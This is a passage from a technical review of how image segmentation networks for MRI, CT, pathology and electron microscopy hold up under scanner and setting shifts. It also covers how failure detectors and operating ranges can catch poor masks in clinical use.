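| MPR only | 204 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.74 |
| Thick MPR only | 197 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.71 |
| SPACE only | 156 | 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.71 |

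The networks trained on all sequences outperformed those trained on a single sequence, even on that sequence. Network design mattered most when the training set was narrow. On MPR scans, DUCK-Net led by 0.13 after training on SPACE alone but by only 0.02 after training on all sequences.

Part of the improvement must come from the larger number of scans. Shin and colleagues also trained on smaller, balanced mixtures to separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. The average Dice was 0.25 with 89 scans and 0.67 with either 298 or 342. They infer from the plateau that quantity alone does not explain the benefit of mixing sequences.

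Their other results make this doubtful. The DUCK-Net trained on 204 MPR scans averages 0.80 over the three tests, and the networks trained on all 889 scans average 0.81 and 0.83. If these scores are comparable with those for the mixed sets, training on 342 mixed scans gave lower accuracy than training on 204 MPR scans, and accuracy rose again with more scans. A fairer test would compare a mixed set with a single-sequence set of the same size.

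The network trained on 298 mixed scans still missed most small metastases. It found only 42% of those under 0.4 mL, the volume of a ball about 9 mm across, compared with 88% of the rest. Of the 547 metastases in the test scans, 395 were under 0.4 mL, but they have little effect on the overall Dice score because they contain few voxels.

The full training set included every test sequence, so the experiment did not test the network on a new one. Hindsholm, Andersen and colleagues (2023) tested unfamiliar scanners in *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI*. They trained an nnU-Net on scans of 571 multiple sclerosis patients from seven scanners, then trained seven more networks, each without a different one of the scanners. None of these differed significantly, on the scanner it had not seen, from the network trained on all seven.

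The test had only about 15 patients per scanner, so it could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. Dice scores had a standard deviation of 0.11 between patients, so a comparison of two independent groups of 15 would need a difference of about 0.08 to reach significance. Comparing both scores for each patient could detect a smaller difference. The training set also often included scanners similar to the one left out. For example, three of the four Siemens scanners used the same types of sequence.

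The two experiments removed very different amounts of variety from the training data. Hindsholm and colleagues kept six scanners, while Shin and colleagues trained each specialist network on only one sequence. Adding the first few scanners or sequences to a uniform training set may therefore help more than adding the seventh, provided there are enough scans of each kind. When Hindsholm and colleagues trained on only 57 patients, using one scanner worked slightly better than using all seven. With 115 patients from all seven scanners, accuracy was close to that of the full set.

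This suggests that a laboratory should cover each main protocol with a reasonable number of scans before looking for rarer protocols. Neither study ordered its scanners or sequences by the size of the shift, so neither can show whether more varied training data slowed the loss of accuracy as the shift grew or changed the point at which the network failed.

### Choosing harder images, and what they cost

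If annotators have time to label only one more group of images, the hardest group can be the best choice. Sytwu and colleagues' networks generally transferred better from hard images to easy ones than the reverse. Rangel DaCosta and Scott's networks generalised best when trained at zero defocus, even though their loss on zero-defocus images was high.

A likely reason is that networks can learn shortcuts from easy images. In a clear micrograph, a particle is both darker than the background and striped. A network can do well on such images by relying on darkness alone, but it then misses faint particles. When darkness is unreliable in the training images, the network has to learn the stripes, which clear images also contain. Adding noise to high-dose images may work the same way, since it weakens the particles' contrast but keeps their stripes.

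Training on hard images does not always improve transfer. Shin and colleagues found that SPACE scans were the hardest for networks trained on all sequences, yet the networks that transferred worst were those trained only on SPACE, which also had the fewest training scans. Hard images help only if there are enough of them and they share features with the easier images.

Networks trained on hard images can score lower even on similar images, because hard images contain less information. Networks that Sytwu and colleagues trained on silver or cadmium selenide did not score very highly even on the same material. Annotators also make more mistakes when they can hardly see the object, so outlining particles in clear images and adding noise afterwards is safer, as is simulating hard images, because the simulation also provides the masks.

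Breadth has a price of its own when the number of training images stays the same. Rangel DaCosta and colleagues compared their networks trained on 8,000 simulated gold images with others trained on the same number of cadmium selenide images, or on half of each. These are the best F1 scores on real micrographs:

| Simulated training images | Large gold | Small gold | Cadmium selenide |
|---|---|---|---|
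| Gold | 0.915 | 0.808 | 0.648 |
| Half of each | 0.884 | 0.863 | 0.731 |
| Cadmium selenide | 0.799 | 0.852 | 0.752 |

The mixed network scored 0.031 lower than the gold specialist on large gold and 0.083 higher on cadmium selenide. These cases differ in material rather than microscope, but a laboratory faces the same choice when it divides a fixed budget between settings. A laboratory that uses one setting for nearly all its work may do better with a specialist network.

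### Rewarding consistent predictions

Augmentation asks for the correct label on every altered image. Consistency training also asks for the same prediction on an image and its altered copy. Miranda Ruiz, Lahrmann and colleagues (2023), in *CNN stability training improves robustness to scanner and IHC-based image variability*, applied it to cervical tissue, where the task is to find the epithelium, the surface layer in which cervical cancer usually begins. Their loss is

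L = cross-entropy on the original + α · Σ p_k · log(p_k / p′_k)

where p and p′ are the class probabilities for the original and the altered copy. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in the copy, the second term is 0.23 before multiplication by α. It is zero when the two predictions agree, even if both are wrong, so the first term has to keep the predictions accurate.

The network labelled whole square tiles about 58 micrometres wide, so its masks were coarse. Miranda Ruiz and colleagues trained it on 114 slides from one scanner, the NanoZoomer HT, all stained for the protein p16. For testing, they scanned one set of p16 slides on three scanners and once deliberately out of focus. They also stained neighbouring slices of the same tissue for two other proteins, CD3 and CD8.

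The scores are AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random epithelium tile above a random tile of other tissue. The table compares ordinary training with mild augmentation and two versions of consistency training. The first version uses a high weight (α = 10) and mild alterations, and the second uses a low weight (α = 1) and strong alterations, including heavy blur.

| Test slides | Ordinary | Augmentation | Consistency, mild alterations | Consistency, strong alterations |
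|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanner and stain | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Out of focus | 0.919 | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.940 |
| NanoZoomer XR | 0.928 | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.968 |
| NanoZoomer S360 | 0.905 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| CD3 stain | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.975 |
| CD8 stain | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.975 |

Training with mild image alterations reduced the loss on the S360 scanner from 0.081 to 0.028. The score under the original conditions did not fall, so the network did become less sensitive to the scanner. Only strong alterations improved results on out-of-focus slides, and they lowered the score under the original conditions by 0.008. Differences in staining had caused little loss even without the alterations.

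Too much weight on consistency can lower accuracy. At α = 100, the out-of-focus score fell to 0.867. Ryu and colleagues' networks similarly lost accuracy when training rewarded agreement too strongly. The method already doubles the computation in training, and finding suitable values by trial and error, as Miranda Ruiz and colleagues did, multiplies it further.

They conclude that consistency training beats augmentation, but the comparison is uneven for blur. After one augmented network did badly, they divided the blur width by 255 in the later augmentation runs, which leaves almost no blur. They also chose the best version for each test set after seeing the results, which favours the method with more versions.

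AUC can also stay the same when a network fails abruptly. If a new scanner lowered every epithelium tile's probability from 0.7 to 0.4 and every other tile's from 0.3 to 0.1, the AUC would not change because the ranking would be the same, but the mask at a threshold of 0.5 would be empty.

### Starting from pretrained models

Users who cannot train a network from scratch can adapt a large pretrained model. In *RobustMedSAM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined parts of two versions of the Segment Anything model (SAM). The encoder, which turns the image into features, came from MedSAM, a version trained on medical images. The decoder, which draws the mask, came from RobustSAM, a version trained on corrupted photographs. They then trained only the decoder, using 35 medical datasets and 12 kinds of artificial corruption.

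A user shows these models which object to outline by marking points on it or drawing a box around it. With three points, the average Dice scores on six of the datasets were:

| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.621 | 0.613 |
| RobustMedSAM | 0.620 | 0.719 |

Li and colleagues describe the gain of 0.106 on corrupted images as greater robustness, but SAM lost only 0.008 to corruption, so there was almost no loss to prevent. The training adapted the model to corrupted medical images rather than slowing a decline in accuracy. The scores are averages over many corruptions, so they cannot show whether any point of failure moved. RobustMedSAM did worse on clean images than on corrupted ones, probably because its training compared only the masks for corrupted images with the correct masks. Comparing the masks for clean images with the correct ones as well might raise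 the scores on both.

On corrupted images from six datasets left out of training, the gain over SAM was smaller, with the score rising from 0.455 to 0.493. In one set of retinal images, where the object is a network of thin blood vessels, the score fell from 0.153 to 0.121. All the corruptions were artificial, and Li and colleagues did not train MedSAM on the same corrupted images, so the benefit of combining the two models is still uncertain.

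The type of prompt made a larger difference than the new training. On corrupted images, MedSAM scored 0.201 with points and 0.801 with a box, compared with 0.804 for RobustMedSAM with a box. A user who can draw a box around the object should therefore try MedSAM with a box before doing any further training.

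## Catching failures in use and setting an operating range

In routine use there are no reference masks, so a laboratory cannot directly measure how accurate a network's masks are. It can run software that scores each new mask and flags those that seem unreliable, and it can limit the settings at which it uses the network. It needs to do both, because even good software misses some failures, and the number it misses grows with the number that occur.

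### Why confidence can stay high while the mask collapses

Softmax scores each class only relative to the others, so its probabilities cannot show that an image is unlike anything in the training set. For example, if a new scanner removes most of the contrast between a tumour and healthy tissue, the network may assign a high probability to background at every pixel, as in the earlier case of drift towards a constant prediction.

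A network can also mark an object that isn't there. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, gave a lung tumour network CT scans of other conditions, such as blood clots in the lungs, and of healthy abdomens. It marked at least one "tumour" in almost 90% of them. Its activations there were lower on average than for real tumours, but the two ranges overlapped, so no threshold could separate them completely.

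Confidence also becomes a less accurate measure of how often the network is right. In a well-calibrated network, 90% of the pixels with a confidence of 0.9 have the correct label. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues took networks trained on clear daytime street scenes and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night. The segmentation error grew two- to threefold, while the calibration error grew about fortyfold. Temperature scaling, which divides all activations by a constant before softmax, helped little on the unfamiliar images because the constant had been chosen using familiar ones.

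### How detectors score a mask

The simplest detectors use the entropy of the softmax probabilities. For C classes, the entropy at a pixel is

H = −(1/log C) · Σ p_k · log p_k

H is 1 when all classes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. With two classes, it is 0.47 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. Averaging H over the image gives one score, but the score depends on the size of the object. Most uncertain pixels lie along edges, so an organ twice as wide has about twice the total entropy even if its mask is equally good. A tumour that the network misses completely may add almost no entropy. Averaging only inside the mask does not help, because a missed tumour has no mask. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) therefore counts completely missed structures separately, as undetectable failures.

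An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Each network produces a mask, and the detector averages the Dice overlap over all pairs of masks. For example, if the three pairs among three masks have overlaps of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.58, the score is 0.71. The detector raises an alarm when the score is low. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it trains only one network and runs it several times, randomly switching off some of its units each time. Both methods fail when all the masks contain the same mistake.

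Feature distance measures how unusual an image is to the network, whatever the mask looks like. González and colleagues calculate it in five steps:

1. Divide each training scan into patches and record the network's features at the end of the downsampling path.
2. Average neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain per patch, and write them as a list z.
3. Calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists over the training patches.
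4. For each patch of a new scan, calculate the Mahalanobis distance, D = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
5. Combine the patches into one average for the scan, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the value that covers 95% of the training scans.

The covariance matters because features tend to vary together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but D is about 4 for the first and 80 for the second, because the two features rarely move in opposite directions. Calculating D requires access to the network's features. For closed software, *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using features from a separate image model, which is given the scan with the mask drawn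 on it.

A learned monitor is a second model trained to recognise failures. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) describes one built for a U-Net that outlines instruments in surgical video. For each frame, the monitor calculates 22 numbers that describe the network's confidence, the shape of the mask, its change from earlier frames, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and glare of the image. A set of decision trees, trained on frames with known correct masks, learns which combinations of these numbers go with failure. It then gives each new frame a risk between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the risk is above a chosen threshold.

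Another way to catch failures is to disturb the network and see whether its mask changes. Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, do this for glioma, a type of brain tumour. They replace the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel with those from a training scan, which roughly imitates a change in the scan's style. They repeat this with four training scans and compare the new masks with the original. The score is 1 minus the average Dice overlap, so an overlap of 0.85 gives a score of 0.15. A higher score means a less reliable mask.

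### Detecting a shift is not detecting a failure

In 2022, González and colleagues tested feature distance on an nnU-Net trained on 160 chest CT scans of Covid-19 patients. They used it to flag scans from two other collections as unfamiliar. It missed 4% of them, while a detector based on the highest softmax probability missed 84%. None of the scans that feature distance missed had a Dice score below 0.6, the study's threshold for a poor mask.

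However, the detector also flagged unfamiliar scans that the network had segmented well, and it missed familiar scans on which the network had failed because the lesions were small or unusual. Artificial image artefacts were harder to recognise, and the detector let through 45% of the scans that contained them. Some of those scans had good masks, so letting them through was harmless, but others had poor masks.

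*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested how well methods recognise shifted scans and how well they find poor masks, using six collections of scans. Feature distance was the best at recognising shifted scans on most of the collections, but it was not among the best at finding poor masks. Pairwise Dice between five networks was the best at finding poor masks, followed closely by pairwise Dice between dropout masks.

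The comparison used a risk-coverage curve, which shows the average error of the masks that remain after the detector rejects the least reliable ones. Four masks with Dice scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have an average error of 0.30. Rejecting the worst lowers it to 0.13, while wrongly rejecting one of the best raises it to 0.37. Replacing mean entropy from one network with pairwise Dice from an ensemble lowered the error, averaged over all possible thresholds, by more than 0.1 on the lung and kidney scans. Part of this gain came from the ensemble's better masks. The ensemble still missed some failures. In one kidney scan, its members marked the same region, which was not part of the patient's kidneys.

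A hospital with a new scanner needs to know which masks are wrong. A detector that only looks for shift might flag every scan from that scanner. That is a good reason to retest the network, but it does not help staff choose which masks to correct.

### Newer tests on surgical video and brain scans

Researchers usually report a failure detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen good mask. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate failures as safer than good masks.

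Pham and colleagues corrupted their video frames in six ways, at five levels of severity. They trained the monitor on five kinds of corruption and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each kind. Its overall AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for entropy, so the monitor had generalized to kinds of corruption it was not trained on.

A monitor could do well on this test just by recognising damaged frames. To rule this out, Pham and colleagues compared good and bad masks among damaged frames only, and the AUROC was 0.95. But severe damage causes more failures and is easy to recognise, so this figure still partly reflects image quality. Within a single level of severity, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, which is a fairer estimate. These figures are all uncertain because the test frames came from only three operations.

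A single threshold that missed 10% of failures overall missed 50.5% at the mildest level of damage and 5.2% at the most severe. Setting a separate threshold for each level brought the share of missed failures to about 10% throughout, but false alarms at the mildest level rose from 12.8% to 58.7% of good masks. In video at 25 frames per second, even 12.8% would mean about three false alarms every second. Separate thresholds also require knowing how severe the damage is, which was possible here only because Pham and colleagues had added the damage themselves.

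Le and colleagues used real differences between hospitals. They trained each network on one of two glioma collections, BraTS or UTSW, and tested it on both. They counted the worst 20% of masks in each test as failures.

| Detector | Networks needed | Mean AUROC over the four tests | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.836 | 0.760 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3 | 0.872 | 0.808 |
| Replaced feature statistics | 1 | 0.873 | 0.826 |
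| Replaced feature statistics and entropy | 1 | 0.891 | 0.826 |

Entropy did worst on scans from the other collection. Replacing the feature statistics matched the ensemble while using only one network, but on the largest test (357 scans), the combined method and the ensemble scored almost the same (0.895 and 0.899). Le and colleagues also chose the combination using the same data, so it needs testing on new patients. Because failures are always defined as the worst 20% of masks, the results show how well each detector ranks masks, but not how many masks are too poor to use.

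They also found that training a network to ignore changes in feature statistics made this detector less effective without consistently improving the masks. A laboratory that retrains its network for a wider range of settings should therefore retest its detector.

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, examined how uncertainty changes as MRI scans get worse. They trained three nnU-Nets on brain tumour scans and tested them on 271 others with increasing noise, blur or bias field, or with changed contrast. At each voxel, they measured disagreement as the variance of the K = 3 tumour probabilities P_m around their mean P̄:

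D = (1/K) · Σ (P_m − P̄)²

The strongest bias field lowered a single network's Dice score only from 0.900 to 0.882. That network's average uncertainty (1 minus its confidence) rose by about 5%, while its calibration error rose by 25%. Disagreement rose by 23% under the bias field and by 31% under the strongest blur.

These percentages overstate how sensitive disagreement is, because variance is a squared quantity. A 31% rise in variance means a rise of about 14% in the typical difference between networks, still well above 5%. Shet and colleagues also measured both signals only in and around the predicted and true tumours. A hospital would have to use a different region, because it does not know where the true tumour is. The accuracy loss was also small, so the test shows that disagreement responds to mild changes, but not that it would identify the masks that fail in a collapse.

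A related ensemble of five networks often missed small separate tumours in the official BraTS-GoAT validation scans, which were not used to train it. Shet and colleagues could not test whether disagreement would have revealed these omissions.

### Why the results on uncertainty disagree

*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* concludes that uncertainty rises with degradation and can flag failures. The study ran an Attention U-Net 30 times per image with dropout, averaged the probabilities, and used the mean entropy to find masks with a Dice score below 0.65. Its full results are less favourable than this conclusion suggests. The table compares them with the AUROC of entropy in Pham and colleagues' study.

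| Corruption | Simulated brain tumours (*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*) | Surgical instruments (Pham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Noise | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Motion blur | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Defocus or Gaussian blur | 0.11 | 0.46 |

In both studies, entropy detected failures caused by contrast changes but not those caused by blur. Their results for noise differ, perhaps because one study averages 30 dropout runs and the other uses a single run, or because the segmented objects differ. The brain tumour figures come from 120 image slices at the third of five severity levels, while the surgical figures cover all five levels. Under blur, the tumour masks still had an average Dice score of 0.95, so only a few slices can have failed, and the very low AUROC values for blur may depend on those few.

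Object size could explain AUROC values below 0.5. Small tumours are easier to miss, and they have short edges, so their slices have a low average entropy. Covering parts of the image with blank patches caused more failures (average Dice score 0.79), and entropy was a poor indicator of those too, with an AUROC of 0.29. A blank patch can hide a tumour completely, leaving little in the image to raise the entropy.

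It is unclear how much dropout reduced the collapse under noise, because the tests with and without it used different slices. At the third noise level, the averaged masks from the dropout test had a Dice score of 0.91, while a single run without dropout scored 0.49. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* attributes the difference to averaging. However, all 120 slices in the dropout test contained tumour, while many of the 400 slices in the single run did not. If a few stray pixels reduced the score of a tumour-free slice from 1 to almost 0, the choice of slices could explain much of the difference.

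Failures can remain hard to find as image damage becomes more severe. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), mild noise and blur lowered the Dice score from 0.76 to 0.52 and the AUROC for finding wrong pixels from 0.77 to 0.65. Strong damage lowered Dice further, to 0.19, but the AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.66. When this AUROC falls below about 0.70, the paper recommends using uncertainty only to rank whole images.

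Shet and colleagues' result is consistent with these findings, because average uncertainty can rise when a setting changes even if the bad masks at the new setting are no more uncertain than the good ones. That rise can warn a laboratory that conditions have changed, but the laboratory can use uncertainty to pick out the masks to correct only if it is higher for the bad ones.

A laboratory can check both with the images it made for its degradation curve. At each setting, it can calculate the average uncertainty and the share of poor masks that the detector catches. If the detector works for changes in contrast but not for blur, the laboratory needs a separate check of image sharpness.

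### From a measured curve to an operating range

The operating range is the span of settings over which the network meets a stated quality requirement. A laboratory can set it in five steps:

1. Choose the minimum quality for a single mask and the share of masks that may fall below it, for example a Dice score of 0.80 and 5%.
2. At each tested setting, count the masks below the minimum. The average score alone can hide them.
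3. Starting at the training setting, move outwards in each direction until the requirement is no longer met. The last setting that meets it is the provisional limit.
4. Move the limit back by a margin for errors in the instrument's setting and for differences between images.
5. Outside the range, repeat the scan, outline the object by hand, or have an expert check every mask.

The number of test images limits what the second step can establish. If none of 20 independent images fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). It takes about 60 images without a failure to bring this down to 5%.

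The margin depends on the shape of the curve. For simplicity, assume that every image behaves like the average image for the two imaginary networks from the first section. The gradual network loses 0.015 of Dice per step and still meets the minimum of 0.80 at the sixth step. The abrupt network scores 0.89 at the fourteenth step and 0.60 at the fifteenth. Suppose the instrument's true setting varies around the displayed one with a standard deviation of one step.

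For the gradual network, a margin of one step may be enough, which puts the limit at the fifth step. Even if the true setting is three steps further out, the score is 0.78, just below the minimum. The same margin would put the abrupt network's limit at the thirteenth step. In 16% of scans taken at that limit, the true setting would lie beyond the fourteenth step, and the score could drop to 0.60. A margin of three steps reduces that share to about 0.1% and puts the limit at the eleventh step.

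If images collapse at different steps, the margin should start from the last good step before the earliest collapse. If one test image fails at the twelfth step, its last good step is the eleventh, and the limit moves to the eighth. If the laboratory has tested only every fifth step, the margin should start from the last good result, because the laboratory has to assume that the collapse comes immediately after it.

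When several settings vary, the laboratory also has to test them in combination, because separate limits for each setting could allow a harmful combination. In Posselt and colleagues' stress test, shortening both the echo time and the inversion time did far more harm than shortening either alone.

Alarm thresholds also have an operating range. Some methods use labelled images to set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a stated limit. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds on average over the conditions of those images. Weighting the images to resemble the new conditions can restore the guarantee, but *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) warns that this may not be enough if the relation between images and correct masks has also changed. The labelled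 images should therefore include settings near the limits of the range, where failures are more common.

### The same monitor with more failures

A hypothetical hospital segments 1,000 scans and uses a monitor that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good masks. The table shows what happens if a change in settings raises the failure rate from 5% to 40%.

| | 5% of masks fail | 40% of masks fail |
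|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 400 |
| Failures caught | 40 | 320 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 80 |
| False alarms | 95 | 60 |
| Masks to review | 135 | 380 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 84% |
| Share of accepted masks that are bad | 1.2% | 12.9% |

The monitor has not changed, but it now misses 80 bad masks instead of 10. Staff might think it has improved, because 84% of its alarms are now correct. Its catch rate could also fall under the new conditions, as happened with mild damage in Pham and colleagues' test. If the rate fell to 50%, the monitor would miss 200 bad masks.

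*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) points out that the benefit of flagging masks for review depends on how long it takes to review and correct a flagged mask compared with drawing one by hand. With 380 masks to review, returning to the old settings may take less time.

The share of scans that raise an alarm gives an early warning. If the monitor flags 80% of failures and 10% of good scans, the alarm share is a = 0.8f + 0.1(1 − f), where f is the share of failures, so f = (a − 0.1)/0.7. As long as those two rates hold, a rise in alarms from 13.5% to 38% implies a rise in failures from 5% to 40%. If failure is gradual, the alarm share would rise slowly as the instrument drifted, giving staff time to react. If it is abrupt, the share could jump after a single adjustment, so staff should check it after every service or software update.

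This warning fails if the monitor cannot detect the network's new mistakes. An expert should therefore also check a random sample of the masks that raised no alarm. In a sample of 60, the expert would expect to find about one bad mask in the first case and about eight in the second.
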